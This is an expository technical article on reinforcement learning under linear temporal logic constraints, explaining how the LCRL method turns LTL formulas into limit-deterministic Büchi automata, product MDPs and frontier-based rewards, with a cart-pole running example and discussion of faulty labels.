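# Reinforcement learning under linear temporal logic constraints in unknown continuous-state environments

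## Temporal rules for an agent in an unknown environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it learns to prefer actions that bring more reward in the long run. The agent doesn't need to be told how its environment works, but someone has to write the reward, which is harder than it looks for any task more complicated than "reach this spot". In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023) describe the usual way of designing rewards as tedious parameter tuning that can produce a brittle agent whose behaviour is hard to interpret.

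Linear temporal logic (LTL) gives the designer another way to state the task. It is a formal language for statements about infinite sequences, built from "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". The designer writes a rule such as "always avoid the unsafe region and keep visiting both stations", software turns the rule into a reward, and the agent learns from that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. This is hardest when the agent starts with no model of its environment and the states are real numbers, such as positions and speeds, which no table could list in full.

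The best-known method of this kind, logically-constrained reinforcement learning (LCRL), was developed in stages at the University of Oxford. In January 2018, *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) presented it for environments with finitely many states, such as the squares of a grid, and called it the first algorithm to learn LTL tasks without building a model of the environment. That September, *Logically-Constrained Neural Fitted Q-iteration* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) extended it to continuous states, still with a finite list of actions. *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) was an early version of the extension to continuous actions, such as a push of any strength within a range. The conference paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logics* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2020),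 followed a year later. The 2023 journal version covers all three cases under one set of definitions.

### The cart and its Markov decision process

In one task from the 2020 paper, a cart runs along a frictionless track with a pole hinged to its top, and the agent pushes the cart left or right with a force of up to 10 newtons. A yellow region left of centre spans −2.15 to −1.85 metres, and a green region mirrors it on the right. The track is unsafe beyond 4 metres on either side. The pole starts within 0.05 radians of upright, and a lean of more than 0.21 radians (about 12 degrees) counts as a fall. The agent has to keep the cart travelling between the yellow and green regions forever without letting the pole fall or entering the unsafe parts of the track.

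Researchers model such an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting state s₀ and a transition kernel P, which describes the dynamics. Here S is the set of all lists of n real numbers. For the cart, n is four: position, velocity, the pole's angle and the speed at which that angle changes. P(B | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to a state in the set B. The kernel assigns probabilities to sets because, with real-valued states, the probability of reaching any exact state is usually zero. In a finite environment, P would be a table with a probability for each next state.

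Labels connect the physics to the logic. A label is a basic fact that is true or false of a state, and the labelling function L maps each state to the labels that hold there. The cart example uses three labels: y in the yellow region, g in the green region, and u when the cart is in an unsafe end or the pole has fallen. Most states have no label.

A run is an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … in which every step is possible under P. (The Oxford papers define "possible" through the smallest Borel set that has probability one. For a continuous distribution no such set exists, since one can always remove another point, but the smallest closed set works.) A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies map each state to one action. They are deterministic, and they are memoryless because the choice depends only on the present state. A policy may also map each state to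 a probability distribution over actions.

The return is the sum of rewards along a run, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Since runs are random, learners work with the expected return from a state s under a policy π:

U^π(s) = E^π( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s )

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. An optimal policy maximizes the expected return from every state.

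Knowing U alone would not tell an agent what to do, because it would still need P to work out which action leads to a better next state. The Q-function gets round this. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, so an agent that has the Q-function of an optimal policy simply picks the action with the largest value. Q-learning, the standard algorithm for finite environments, corrects its estimate after every step, where r is the reward just received and s′ the new state:

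Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + μ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and μ is a step size. The rule does not contain P, so the method needs experience but no model. For the cart, a neural network must replace the table of Q-values.

### What the agent does not know

In this literature, an "unknown" environment is one whose transition kernel the agent cannot access, so it can find out what an action does only by trying it. The agent does observe its current state and that state's label, as *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (Cai, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) explicitly assumes, but it has no map of the labels. In Hasanbeig and colleagues' 2020 Mars rover experiments on satellite images, the rover received its coordinates, the label at those coordinates and the task, but never the image.

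So the cart cannot know where the green region or the unsafe ends are until it reaches them. In the finite-state work of January 2018, by contrast, Hasanbeig and colleagues assumed that a robot on a grid also knows the labels of the neighbouring squares, which would let it stop at the edge of a danger it had never entered. This difference matters for safety because an agent without any advance warning can find out where the danger lies only by entering it.

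Both versions also assume the labels are correct. Someone has to supply a sensor or program that reports u exactly when the cart is in trouble, and none of the guarantees in these papers covers a faulty one.

### Formulas about whole runs

An LTL formula is true or false of an entire run, by way of the labels along it. The grammar is short:

φ ::= true | α | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | ○φ | φ U φ

Here α stands for any label, ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not", ○ for "next" and U for "until". "Eventually" (◇) and "always" (□) are abbreviations. The table gives the meaning of each form.

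| Formula | When it holds of a run |
|---|---|
| α | The first state of the run carries the label α |
| ¬φ | φ does not hold of the run |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | Both φ₁ and φ₂ hold of the run |
| ○φ | φ holds of the run that remains after the first state |
| φ₁ U φ₂ | φ₂ holds of the run counted from some step, and φ₁ holds counted from every step before it |
| ◇φ, short for true U φ | φ holds of the run counted from at least one step |
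| □φ, short for ¬◇¬φ | φ holds of the run counted from every step |

Most of the expressive power comes from nesting. □◇y is true if, from every point in the run, the cart still has a visit to yellow ahead of it (or is there already), so it visits yellow infinitely often. Swap the two symbols and the meaning changes: ◇□y is true if the cart at some point enters yellow and never leaves again. The cart's task is

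□◇y ∧ □◇g ∧ □¬u

or in words: always eventually yellow, always eventually green, always not unsafe.

A misprint in one paper shows how much the order of the symbols matters. Cai and colleagues use a cart of the same kind, with the regions closer together (green from −1.44 to −0.96 metres, yellow from 0.96 to 1.44), and write the last part of the task as ¬□Unsafe. This means "not always unsafe", and every run satisfies it at the first step because the pole starts upright. Their description of the task makes clear that they mean □¬Unsafe, "never unsafe", but a program that translated the printed formula literally would produce a task with no safety requirement.

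Cai and colleagues also leave "next" out of their formulas because, they say, it has no real meaning for motion in continuous time. A "step" for the cart is only the simulator's time slice, so the meaning of a rule about the next step would depend on the simulator's settings.

The cart's formula contains a safety property, □¬u, and two liveness properties, □◇y and □◇g. Every run that violates a safety property has a finite opening stretch, which the 2023 paper calls an unsafe prefix, that no continuation can repair. Once the pole has fallen, the formula is false whatever happens next. No finite prefix can violate a liveness property. A cart that has stood idle for a million steps may still roll into yellow on the next step and keep returning to it forever.

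A finite test can refute a safety claim but never confirm one, and it can neither refute nor confirm a claim that something happens infinitely often. Hasanbeig and colleagues report that their trained cart succeeded in all 200 test runs. This is good evidence that the cart can make a number of trips without falling over, but it is not direct evidence that the formula holds, because every run was finite.

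### Why a reward on positions falls short

A simpler reward would ignore the logic and give the agent one point for each step in yellow or green and a large penalty for u. An agent that maximises its return under this scheme drives to one of the two regions and stays there, because it gets a point for every step inside the region and none while crossing the 3.7-metre gap.

Changing the reward amounts does not help. If each position has a fixed reward, a cart that shuttles between the regions forever collects no more reward than one that follows the same route to its highest-reward position and parks there. This ignores the moment the cart needs to brake and the small movements that balance the pole. The parked cart violates the formula, so no reward based on position alone can make shuttling better than every alternative.

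Rewarding the cart for reaching yellow only when it last came from green, and for reaching green only when it last came from yellow, would work. But this reward depends on which color the cart last visited, and the cart's position does not record that. LCRL therefore runs a small state machine, called an automaton, alongside the environment. The automaton reads the labels as they occur, and its current state records the missing history.

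Policies can have the same problem as rewards. Cai and colleagues give the example of a ball that must keep visiting two regions. From the free space between them, the ball must sometimes head for the first and sometimes for the second, but a deterministic policy that depends on the current state alone can do only one of these.

The 2020 paper goes further and calls the cart's shuttling task "impossible to solve with conventional RL"; in its tests, an ordinary learner without the automaton never succeeded. "Impossible" is too strong for this cart, because its state includes velocity. A memoryless policy could in principle push right while the cart moves right, turn round in the green region, and push left on the way back. The ordinary learner lacks a reward that would lead it to such a policy. The need for memory is more serious for a rover whose state is only its coordinates, at least where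 the terrain forces it through the same point in both directions.

### Two standards of success

In a stochastic environment, the same policy can produce different runs, and the formula φ may hold for some and fail for others. The satisfaction probability, written Pr(s..π ⊨ φ), is the probability that a run from state s under policy π satisfies φ. Saying that the policy itself satisfies φ requires deciding how large this probability must be.

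Both 2018 papers say that a policy satisfies φ if the satisfaction probability is greater than zero, which is the weakest possible threshold. Under this definition, a cart that wrecks itself in 99 runs out of 100 satisfies "always not unsafe", provided the hundredth run stays safe forever. A policy can even satisfy both a formula and its negation, because if it makes φ true with probability one half, it also makes ¬φ true with probability one half. People who make safety claims want to bound the chance of a violation, but this definition allows any chance below one.

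The January paper also states a theorem that goes beyond its own definition: the learned policy maximises the satisfaction probability. In the journal version, Hasanbeig and colleagues define the problem as finding the policy with the highest satisfaction probability from every state and determining that probability. Cai and colleagues set the same goal. This is a much better standard because a policy that crashes needlessly no longer meets it.

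Even the maximum satisfaction probability can be low. In one of the 2023 experiments, the agent plays the video game Pacman from an awkward starting position and has to collect two pieces of food without ever meeting a ghost. The learned estimate of this maximum is about 0.29 on the smaller board and 0.28 on the larger one. PRISM, a program that computes such probabilities from a known model, ran out of time on both boards, so there is no independent figure for comparison. If the estimates are right, the best possible player loses about seven games in ten and still fully meets the 2023 standard, so a safety claim needs to give the probability itself, as well as saying that it is the maximum.

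When runs are infinite, maximizing the probability of satisfying a task may not distinguish good policies from bad ones. Suppose that under every policy each round trip of the cart carries at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fall. The chance of completing 1,000 trips is then at most 37%, and the chance of continuing forever is zero. Every policy, careful or reckless, therefore has satisfaction probability zero. Cai and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that at least one policy satisfies the task with non-zero probability, an assumption they describe as mild. It is mild for a simulated cart that nothing disturbs, but it doesn't hold when a task must continue forever on a physical machine that has some chance of breaking down in every hour of operation.

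### What "constraint" means here

Readers who know the wider literature on safe reinforcement learning may expect the word "constraint" to mean something else. In a constrained MDP the agent receives two signals, a reward r for the task and a cost c for damage, and the designer sets a limit d on the second:

maximise E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ) subject to E( c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ) ≤ d

The limit applies to an average, so some damage is allowed as long as the average stays within the limit. LCRL has no second signal and no such limit. The task and the prohibition are both in one formula, which determines the reward. In January 2018, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote that the specification "constrained" the learning (the quotation marks are theirs), meaning that the reward steers the agent towards the behaviour the formula describes and away from unrelated parts of the environment.

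This means the designer doesn't have to choose d, but also that anything left out of the formula, such as fuel consumption, doesn't affect what the agent learns. Researchers who also care about those factors have to optimise a separate task reward alongside the formula.

A formula is either true or false of a run, so satisfaction probability does not measure how bad a failure is. A cart that parks safely in the middle of the track violates the formula because it never visits yellow or green again. A cart that tips over in the third second also violates it, and the two failures count equally, although tipping over is worse. A constrained MDP with a cost on u would distinguish them, as does the reward in the 2020 version of LCRL, which adds a penalty once the formula has become impossible to satisfy.

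## From formula to automaton to product process

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite run, but an agent in the middle of a run needs something it can update after every step. LCRL therefore translates the formula into an automaton. Designers use software for this translation. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* (2020), for example, refers readers to a program called Owl.

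### How the automaton reads and accepts

LCRL uses a limit-deterministic generalised Büchi automaton (LDGBA). It has a finite set of states Q, a start state q₀, a transition function Δ and one or more accepting sets F₁, …, F_f, each of which is a set of automaton states. At each step the automaton reads the set of labels that hold in the environment's current state (often the empty set) and moves as Δ prescribes. If θ is the resulting infinite sequence of automaton states, and inf(θ) is the set of states that θ visits infinitely often, the automaton accepts when

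inf(θ) ∩ F_j ≠ ∅ for every j

so the run has to keep returning to every accepting set. This is the "generalised Büchi" part of the name; a plain Büchi automaton has only one accepting set.

The states of a limit-deterministic automaton are divided into an initial part and a final part. The final part contains all the accepting sets, and no transition leaves it. Each state in it has exactly one successor for each set of labels. The automaton enters the final part by a jump, written ε, which reads no label. In the translation that Hasanbeig and colleagues use, the initial part is also deterministic, so the jumps are the only nondeterministic choices.

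### Why some formulas need jumps

Hasanbeig and colleagues illustrate jumps with the formula a ∧ ○(◇□a ∨ ◇□b). The formula is true if a holds at the first step and, from some later point on, either a holds at every step or b does. They took it from Sickert and Křetínský's *MoChiBA* (2016), which describes a program for checking formulas against known MDPs.

| State | Part | Reads | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
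| q₀ (start) | initial | a: go to q₁ | none |
| q₁ | initial | anything: stay in q₁ | to q₂ or q₃ |
| q₂ | final, accepting | a: stay in q₂ | none |
| q₃ | final, accepting | b: stay in q₃ | none |

Any other label leads to a dead end, which the published diagram leaves out. There is one accepting set, {q₂, q₃}.

Suppose the labels are a, b, a and then b forever. The automaton reads the first a, waits in q₁ for two more steps, jumps to q₃ and stays there. If it had jumped right after the first a, the second a would have sent it to the dead end. So a jump is a guess that the permanent phase has begun, and the final part checks the guess.

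A Büchi automaton without jumps or other choices cannot do this even for ◇□a alone. If one could, it would reach an accepting state after enough steps with a, because an endless run of a satisfies the formula. After one step without a, enough further steps with a would bring it to an accepting state again. If this pattern repeats forever, the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often and therefore accepts, even though a never becomes permanent. Many other formulas, including the cart's, need no guess. *A LTL Fragment for GR(1)-Synthesis* (2011) describes how to tell from a formula's syntax whether a deterministic Büchi automaton can represent it.

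In LCRL the agent makes the guesses. For each automaton state q that a jump can reach, the agent has an extra action ε_q that moves the automaton to q with probability 1 and leaves the environment's state unchanged. The episode ends if the agent guesses wrong.

Letting an agent make an automaton's choices is not safe for every automaton. If the automaton has to guess the result of a coin toss in advance, the agent will be right half the time, and it will estimate the satisfaction probability as one half even for a formula that is certain to hold. Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic* (2016), prove that their translation, the one LCRL uses, avoids this problem. They first show that waiting is harmless, because any sequence of labels that the automaton could accept by jumping now, it could also accept by staying in the initial part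 and jumping later. They then use the fact that a run through a finite MDP settles, with probability 1, into a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. Once it has settled, each "always" part of the formula either holds already or never will, so there is a jump that is right whatever happens next. The best achievable satisfaction probability is therefore the same with the automaton as without it.

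The second step of that proof requires a finite number of states. In a continuous environment, a run may continue forever without revisiting any state, so the proof as it stands does not apply to the cart or the rover.

### An automaton for the cart

An automaton with four states and no jumps can express the cart's task, □◇y ∧ □◇g ∧ □¬u. Each entry in the table gives the next state. The two regions don't overlap, so y and g never hold at the same time.

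| State | Meaning | No label | y | g | Any set with u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (start) | No region reached yet | q₀ | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ |
| q₁ | Yellow was the latest region | q₁ | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ |
| q₂ | Green was the latest region | q₂ | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ |
| q₃ | Rejecting sink | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ |

The accepting sets are F₁ = {q₁} and F₂ = {q₂}. A run can visit both infinitely often only if the cart keeps alternating between yellow and green, and u never occurs, as the formula requires.

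Here are eight moments from one run of the cart. The automaton's state doesn't change during the many time steps between them.

| Moment | Position (metres) | Labels | State after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | none | q₀ |
| 2 | −1.0 | none | q₀ |
| 3 | −1.9 | y | q₁ |
| 4 | 0.3 | none | q₁ |
| 5 | 1.9 | g | q₂ |
| 6 | 2.0 | g | q₂ |
| 7 | 0.3 | none | q₂ |
| 8 | −2.0 | y, u | q₃ |

At moment 8 the cart is back in yellow, but the pole has fallen, so the visit does not count. If the pole had stayed up, the automaton would have returned to q₁.

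Once the automaton enters q₃, it cannot leave and the formula can no longer be satisfied, so q₃ is a rejecting sink. Hasanbeig and colleagues define a rejecting sink as a component that meets three conditions: its states can all reach one another, it doesn't include all the accepting sets, and no larger group of mutually reachable states contains it. Read literally, these conditions also fit q₀, since no transition leads back to it, and an algorithm that stopped at every such component would stop before the cart's first move. The definition also needs to require that no transition leaves the component, as the word "sink" implies.

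The cart's task also has a smaller automaton. For a formula of the same form, Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020) draw an automaton with only two states, one live state and one sink, in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*. Two states are enough because the accepting sets contain transitions instead of states, so reading y and reading g count as different events although both lead back to the live state. This automaton accepts exactly the right runs, but it is too small for the learner because its live state doesn't record whether the cart last visited yellow or green. Oura and colleagues therefore add one bit for each accepting set. A bit becomes 1 when the run uses a transition from its set, and once all the bits are 1 they return to 0. With these bits, their automaton also has four states.

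### The product MDP

A state of the product MDP is a pair (s, q), where s ∈ S is the environment's state and q ∈ Q is the automaton's current state, so the product state space is S × Q. For the cart, this gives four copies of its four-dimensional state space. The actions are the environment's actions plus the jump actions, and the accepting sets become S × F_j.

When the agent takes an ordinary action a in (s, q), the environment draws the next state s′ as it always would, and the automaton reads the labels of s′. For a set B of environment states and an automaton state q′ in a deterministic part, this gives

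P⊗( B × {q′} | (s, q), a ) = P( { s′ ∈ B : Δ(q, L(s′)) = q′ } | s, a )

The right-hand side is the probability that the environment moves to a state in B whose labels take the automaton from q to q′, and the automaton adds no randomness.

Hasanbeig and colleagues define the product to start in (s₀, q₀) and read only the labels of later states, so the automaton never reads the label of s₀. This is harmless for the cart, which starts in an unlabelled position, but not for a ∧ ○(◇□a ∨ ◇□b), which requires a to hold in the first state. In the small MDP that illustrates the definition, the starting state has the label a and the only other state has the label b. A run that moves straight to the second state satisfies the formula but fails because the automaton skips the first label. Sickert and Křetínský avoid the problem by starting their product in q₁, after the automaton has read the first label.

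A program that checks a known model builds the product explicitly. With N environment states and m automaton states, it may have to store N × m pairs, and for a continuous environment it can't list them all. LCRL avoids building the product by having the agent track a single automaton state, q. After each action, the agent observes s′ and its labels, looks up Δ(q, L(s′)) and sets q to the result. When it takes a jump action, it updates q directly. Neither operation uses P, so the agent needs no model of the environment. Hasanbeig and colleagues call this running the product "on-the-fly".

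The stored state also provides memory that the position lacks. The cart is at 0.3 metres at both moments 4 and 7 of the run above, but the pairs (0.3, q₁) and (0.3, q₂) differ, so a policy can head for green from the first and for yellow from the second. The probabilities of the next pair depend only on the current pair and the action, so the product is itself an MDP and ordinary reinforcement learning applies to it. A memoryless policy in the product is a finite-memory policy in the original environment, with q as its memory.

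The automaton also splits a long task into stages. For "reach a, then b, then c", written ◇(a ∧ ◇(b ∧ ◇c)), it has one state for each stage and a final state for success. While the automaton is in its second state, the agent's immediate aim is to reach b. But where the agent reaches b affects how hard it is to reach c, so the stages are not fully independent.

### How large the automaton gets

Every automaton state adds a copy of the environment for the agent to learn about, so the automaton's size affects how much training the agent needs. The usual alternative to an LDGBA is a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has no jumps. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs of sets. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. This condition can express ◇□a without guessing, but it is harder to turn into a reward.

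Hasanbeig and colleagues state that LDGBAs can be exponentially smaller than deterministic Rabin automata for formulas in LTL∖GU, a fragment of LTL in which no "until" appears inside an "always". Although "eventually" abbreviates a kind of "until", the fragment treats it as a separate operator, so □◇y is allowed. A formula of length n in this fragment has an LDGBA with 2^O(n) states, whereas a deterministic Rabin automaton can need 2^(2^O(n)). With the constants set to one and n = 10, the LDGBA bound is 1,024 states and the Rabin bound is a number with 309 digits.

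The singly exponential bound for LTL∖GU guarantees that a small enough automaton exists, but a particular translation may not produce it. In 2017 Kini and Viswanathan pointed out that the 2016 translation by Sickert, Esparza and colleagues can produce doubly exponential automata even for very simple formulas built from "and", "or" and "eventually". Sickert and colleagues had left open whether their method could be adapted to reach the smaller bound on LTL∖GU. Since LCRL uses their translation, the singly exponential bound does not apply to LCRL's automata. Kini and Viswanathan's own translation does reach the bound, on LTL∖GU and on a larger fragment, but they claim the resulting speed-up for qualitative checking, such as whether the satisfaction probability is above zero. They say the 2016 translation also supports calculating the probability itself, which LCRL needs.

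No translation of full LTL can avoid double exponential growth in the worst case. Sickert and colleagues prove this with a family of formulas about lists of n-bit words, in which the word after a marker has to match an earlier word in the list. The automaton has to remember which words have appeared. There are 2^n possible words, so there are 2^(2^n) possible sets of words, while the formula's length grows only with n².

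Their measurements give a better idea of ordinary formulas. The table compares their automata with those of two programs that produce Rabin automata.

| Formula | Limit-deterministic | Rabin (ltl2dstar) | Rabin (Rabinizer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conditions of the form □◇a ∨ ◇□b, joined by "and" | 5 | 4,385 | 13 |
| Three such conditions | 9 | ran out of resources | 198 |
| (□◇a) U (○○○○b) | 16 | 12 | 9 |
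| Total for a collection of 359 formulas | 9,518 | 382,350 | 10,616 |

Each program ran out of time or memory on one or two formulas in the collection, so the totals are slightly incomplete. The total size is about 10% smaller than with the better Rabin translator, though for some formulas the Rabin automaton is smaller. Large reductions come from particular patterns, especially combinations of several "eventually always" conditions. Sickert and Křetínský's example shows the same pattern. Both kinds of automaton start with four states, but adding "or eventually always c, or eventually always d" to the formula increases the Rabin automaton to 26 states and theirs to six.

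The tasks in the reinforcement learning papers are mostly short, so the savings are modest. Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019) report in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* an automaton with five states instead of 11 for a robot that carries pictures between a target and a user, and one with four instead of five for Pacman. The robot moves on a grid of 100 squares, so the smaller automaton reduces the combinations of square and automaton state from 1,100 to 500.

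### When the labels are wrong

The automaton's only input is labels, so a labelling error becomes an error about the task. Suppose the cart's sensor misses u at the moment the pole falls. The automaton stays in q₁ or q₂, and the run still looks like a success to the agent. A fallen pole stays down, so the next reading will probably detect it. But if a rover enters a danger zone for only one step and the sensor misses it, the automaton never registers the violation.

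False alarms also have a permanent effect, because the automaton cannot leave q₃. Even a rare false alarm is certain to happen eventually over an infinite run, just as a fall is if every trip carries a small risk of one. The estimated satisfaction probability is therefore zero for every policy, however well it balances the pole.

Random errors of this kind affect all policies similarly, but a blind spot is worse for safety. If the sensor never reports u in one corner of the unsafe region, the agent has no reason to avoid that corner and will go through it if that shortens the route. The learned policy can then violate the formula on every trip despite having a high estimated probability of satisfying it.

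Hasanbeig and colleagues (2019) model a different kind of label uncertainty. In their "probabilistically-labelled MDP", each state x has a probability P_L(x, ℓ) of showing the set of labels ℓ, because people, targets and obstacles move around. The agent doesn't know these probabilities, but it is assumed to always observe the current labels correctly. The product state is then a triple of environment state, observed labels and automaton state. This handles obstacles that come and go, but not a sensor that fails to report an obstacle. One could apply the same mathematics to a faulty sensor by treating its reports as the labels, but any guarantee would then be about the reports, because the policy would maximise the probability that the sensor never reports "unsafe".

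Most recent work still assumes correct labels. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the labelling function as a set of event detectors that fire when their events are present. *Do It for HER* (2026), which specifies rewards in a first-order temporal logic, criticises the common practice of treating that function as a black box, arguing that it invites errors and makes the formulas harder to interpret. *PlatoLTL* (2026) explicitly assumes correct labels and notes that a real system would have to estimate them by perception.

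*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari et al., 2026) deals with faulty labels directly. It uses reward machines, which are automata with rewards on their transitions and special states for final success and final failure. Its method, Prob-IRM, uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that an event occurred, given the sensor's output. This probability can differ greatly from what the sensor reports. If the cart were unsafe in one step out of 1,000, and the sensor were right 99% of the time in both safe and unsafe states, an "unsafe" report would be correct only about 9% of the time.

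The agent then no longer has a single machine state q but a belief b, which assigns a probability to each state. For an automaton like the cart's, the update would be

b′(q′) = Σ b(q) · Pr( Δ(q, L) = q′ | sensor output )

with the sum over all states q. After one alarm from the sensor just described, a cart that had been safe until then would have a belief of about 9% in q₃, where the ordinary method would have ended the episode. The belief in q₃ never falls under this update, since no transition leaves the sink, so repeated false alarms still add up.

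Prob-IRM also learns the reward machine itself from noisy records, and relearns it whenever the agent produces a record that probably doesn't fit. In tests with discrete and continuous states, Parac and colleagues found that it performed about as well as learners with handwritten machines and better than a recurrent neural network, which has to learn what to remember. Those tasks end in success or failure, but the cart's task never ends, so even rare errors could eventually do damage. Bayes' rule also needs an estimate of the sensor's error rates, which would not account for an unknown blind spot.

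For LTL, *PlatoLTL* cites two earlier remedies. Hatanaka and colleagues (2023) use policies that choose queries as well as actions, and Li and colleagues (2024) use beliefs over automaton states. *PlatoLTL* leaves open how to calculate the extra rewards that guide its agent through the automaton when the agent has only a belief about which state the automaton is in.

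## Rewarding state-action pairs by progress through the automaton

The automaton's state records which stage of the task the agent has reached, but reinforcement learning also needs a numerical reward after every action. LCRL bases this reward on the automaton's accepting sets. A run satisfies the formula if it keeps returning to all of these sets, so the reward is positive when the agent enters a set that is due for a visit and zero when it enters one it has just visited.

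### The reward rule

The accepting sets that are still due make up the accepting frontier. Let F = {F₁, …, F_f} be the family of all accepting sets and let T be the frontier, which starts out equal to F. When action a takes the agent from (s, q) to (s′, q′), the reward is

R((s, q), a) = r_p if q′ belongs to a set in T, and r_n otherwise

Here r_p is a positive constant and r_n is zero, apart from a small random term that LCRL adds to both when it uses neural networks. The reward depends on where the action leads, so in a random environment the same action in the same state may earn r_p one time and r_n another.

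LCRL updates the frontier after it has computed the reward. In the journal version, Hasanbeig and colleagues apply this rule for each accepting set F_j:

| Condition | New frontier |
|---|---|
| q′ is in F_j, and T is not {F_j} | T without F_j |
| q′ is in F_j, T = {F_j}, and F has other members | F without F_j |
| Anything else | T, unchanged |

The second row applies when the agent has just visited the last set left in the frontier. This completes a round, and the frontier resets to every set except the one the agent is in. If the frontier included that set too, the agent could collect a second reward by standing still.

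With two or more accepting sets, a run earns infinitely many rewards exactly when the automaton accepts it. If the run stops visiting some set F_k, it can complete at most one more round. After that, F_k stays in the frontier, the other sets drop out one by one, and the rewards stop. If the run visits every set infinitely often, the frontier always contains a set that the run will enter again, so the run always earns another reward.

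The designer has almost nothing to tune, because doubling r_p doubles every return without changing the ranking of policies. With a Rabin automaton, the rule would be longer because, as Hasanbeig and colleagues point out, the learner needs a separate reward assignment for each of the automaton's pairs of sets.

### The cart's rewards, step by step

The cart's automaton has the accepting sets F₁ = {q₁} for yellow and F₂ = {q₂} for green. Here are the eight moments of the earlier run again, with the frontier and the reward.

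| Moment | Labels | Automaton state | Frontier before | Reward | Frontier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | none | q₀ | {F₁, F₂} | – | {F₁, F₂} |
| 2 | none | q₀ | {F₁, F₂} | 0 | {F₁, F₂} |
| 3 | y | q₁ | {F₁, F₂} | r_p | {F₂} |
| 4 | none | q₁ | {F₂} | 0 | {F₂} |
| 5 | g | q₂ | {F₂} | r_p | {F₁} |
| 6 | g | q₂ | {F₁} | 0 | {F₁} |
| 7 | none | q₂ | {F₁} | 0 | {F₁} |
| 8 | y, u | q₃ | {F₁} | 0 | {F₁} |

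At moment 5 the cart completes its first round, and the frontier goes from {F₂} to {F₁}. The cart earns nothing at moment 6, even though it is in green, because green is no longer due. A cart that parks in yellow for the rest of its run therefore earns r_p only once, whereas the position reward considered at the start would have given it a point at every step. A cart that shuttles between yellow and green earns r_p on every crossing.

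### Entering the unsafe region costs only future reward

At moment 8 the pole has fallen and the reward is zero, the same as for rolling along an empty stretch of track. Neither of LCRL's two rewards is negative, so the cart only misses the r_p it would have received at moment 8 and on every later crossing had the pole stayed up. Once the automaton is in q₃, which belongs to no accepting set, every later reward is zero.

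So when the pole falls, the agent loses the reward it could otherwise expect. This discourages dangerous behaviour only after the agent has learned to expect some reward. The loss is large for a trained cart, but it is zero for a cart that has not yet found yellow or green, because all its estimates are still zero and a fallen pole looks no worse than an upright one.

The same indifference arises when the task is impossible. Suppose a wall seals off the green region. The cart receives r_p for its first visit to yellow, the frontier becomes {F₂}, and from then on every course of action earns zero, including letting the pole fall. Hasanbeig and colleagues state that when no policy can satisfy the formula, LCRL finds the one that comes closest, meaning that its runs visit the largest number of distinct accepting sets. They also claim in their proof that the policy keeps visiting those sets in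 the long run. This does not follow, because the cart receives the same reward for reaching yellow once as for returning to it forever. A penalty for entering the sink, which the 2020 version of LCRL has, would at least make letting the pole fall worse than keeping it upright.

Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2021) design a reward for such cases in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton*. They consider a robot that has to keep visiting two regions, one of which is surrounded by obstacles. They relax the product so that the robot may depart from the original task, and subtract a violation cost that grows with the size of the departure. They state that a policy with the highest expected return first meets the relaxed acceptance condition and then keeps the long-run violation cost low.

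The missing penalty also makes the starting values of Q-learning matter more than usual. LCRL ends the episode when the automaton enters a rejecting sink, so the agent never acts there and never corrects the Q-values of sink states. Hasanbeig and colleagues allow arbitrary finite starting values, and programmers often choose high ones to encourage exploration. With LCRL, the agent would then learn that letting the cart fall leads to a permanently valuable state, so the sink's Q-values have to start at zero.

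### Automata with one accepting set

In their September 2018 paper, Hasanbeig and colleagues used a slightly different frontier. They merged all the accepting sets into one set of automaton states and removed the states of F_j from it on each visit to F_j. If the frontier equalled F_j, they instead reset it to the union of all accepting sets minus F_j.

This fails if there is only one accepting set, as in the task □◇y ("keep visiting yellow"). The frontier starts as F₁, the first visit triggers a reset, and the reset gives F₁ minus F₁, which is empty. The rule cannot refill an empty frontier, so the cart earns only one reward in its whole run. A cart that visits yellow once and never returns therefore does as well as one that keeps returning.

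The journal version prevents this with the condition that F has other members. With a single accepting set, the condition is false, so the last row of the table applies and the frontier stays {F₁}. The agent then earns r_p at every step that ends in F₁. If the automaton's accepting state means "in yellow now", a cart parked in yellow earns r_p at every step. This is correct because parking in yellow satisfies □◇y.

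Merging the sets also causes problems when accepting sets overlap. Suppose F₁ = {p, r} and F₂ = {r, t}, and a run alternates between p and r. It visits both sets infinitely often, so the automaton accepts it. But the first visit to p removes both p and r from the frontier, leaving only t, so the run never receives another reward. The journal version keeps F₁ and F₂ as separate members of a family, so visiting p removes only F₁, and the next visit to r gives the reward r_p.

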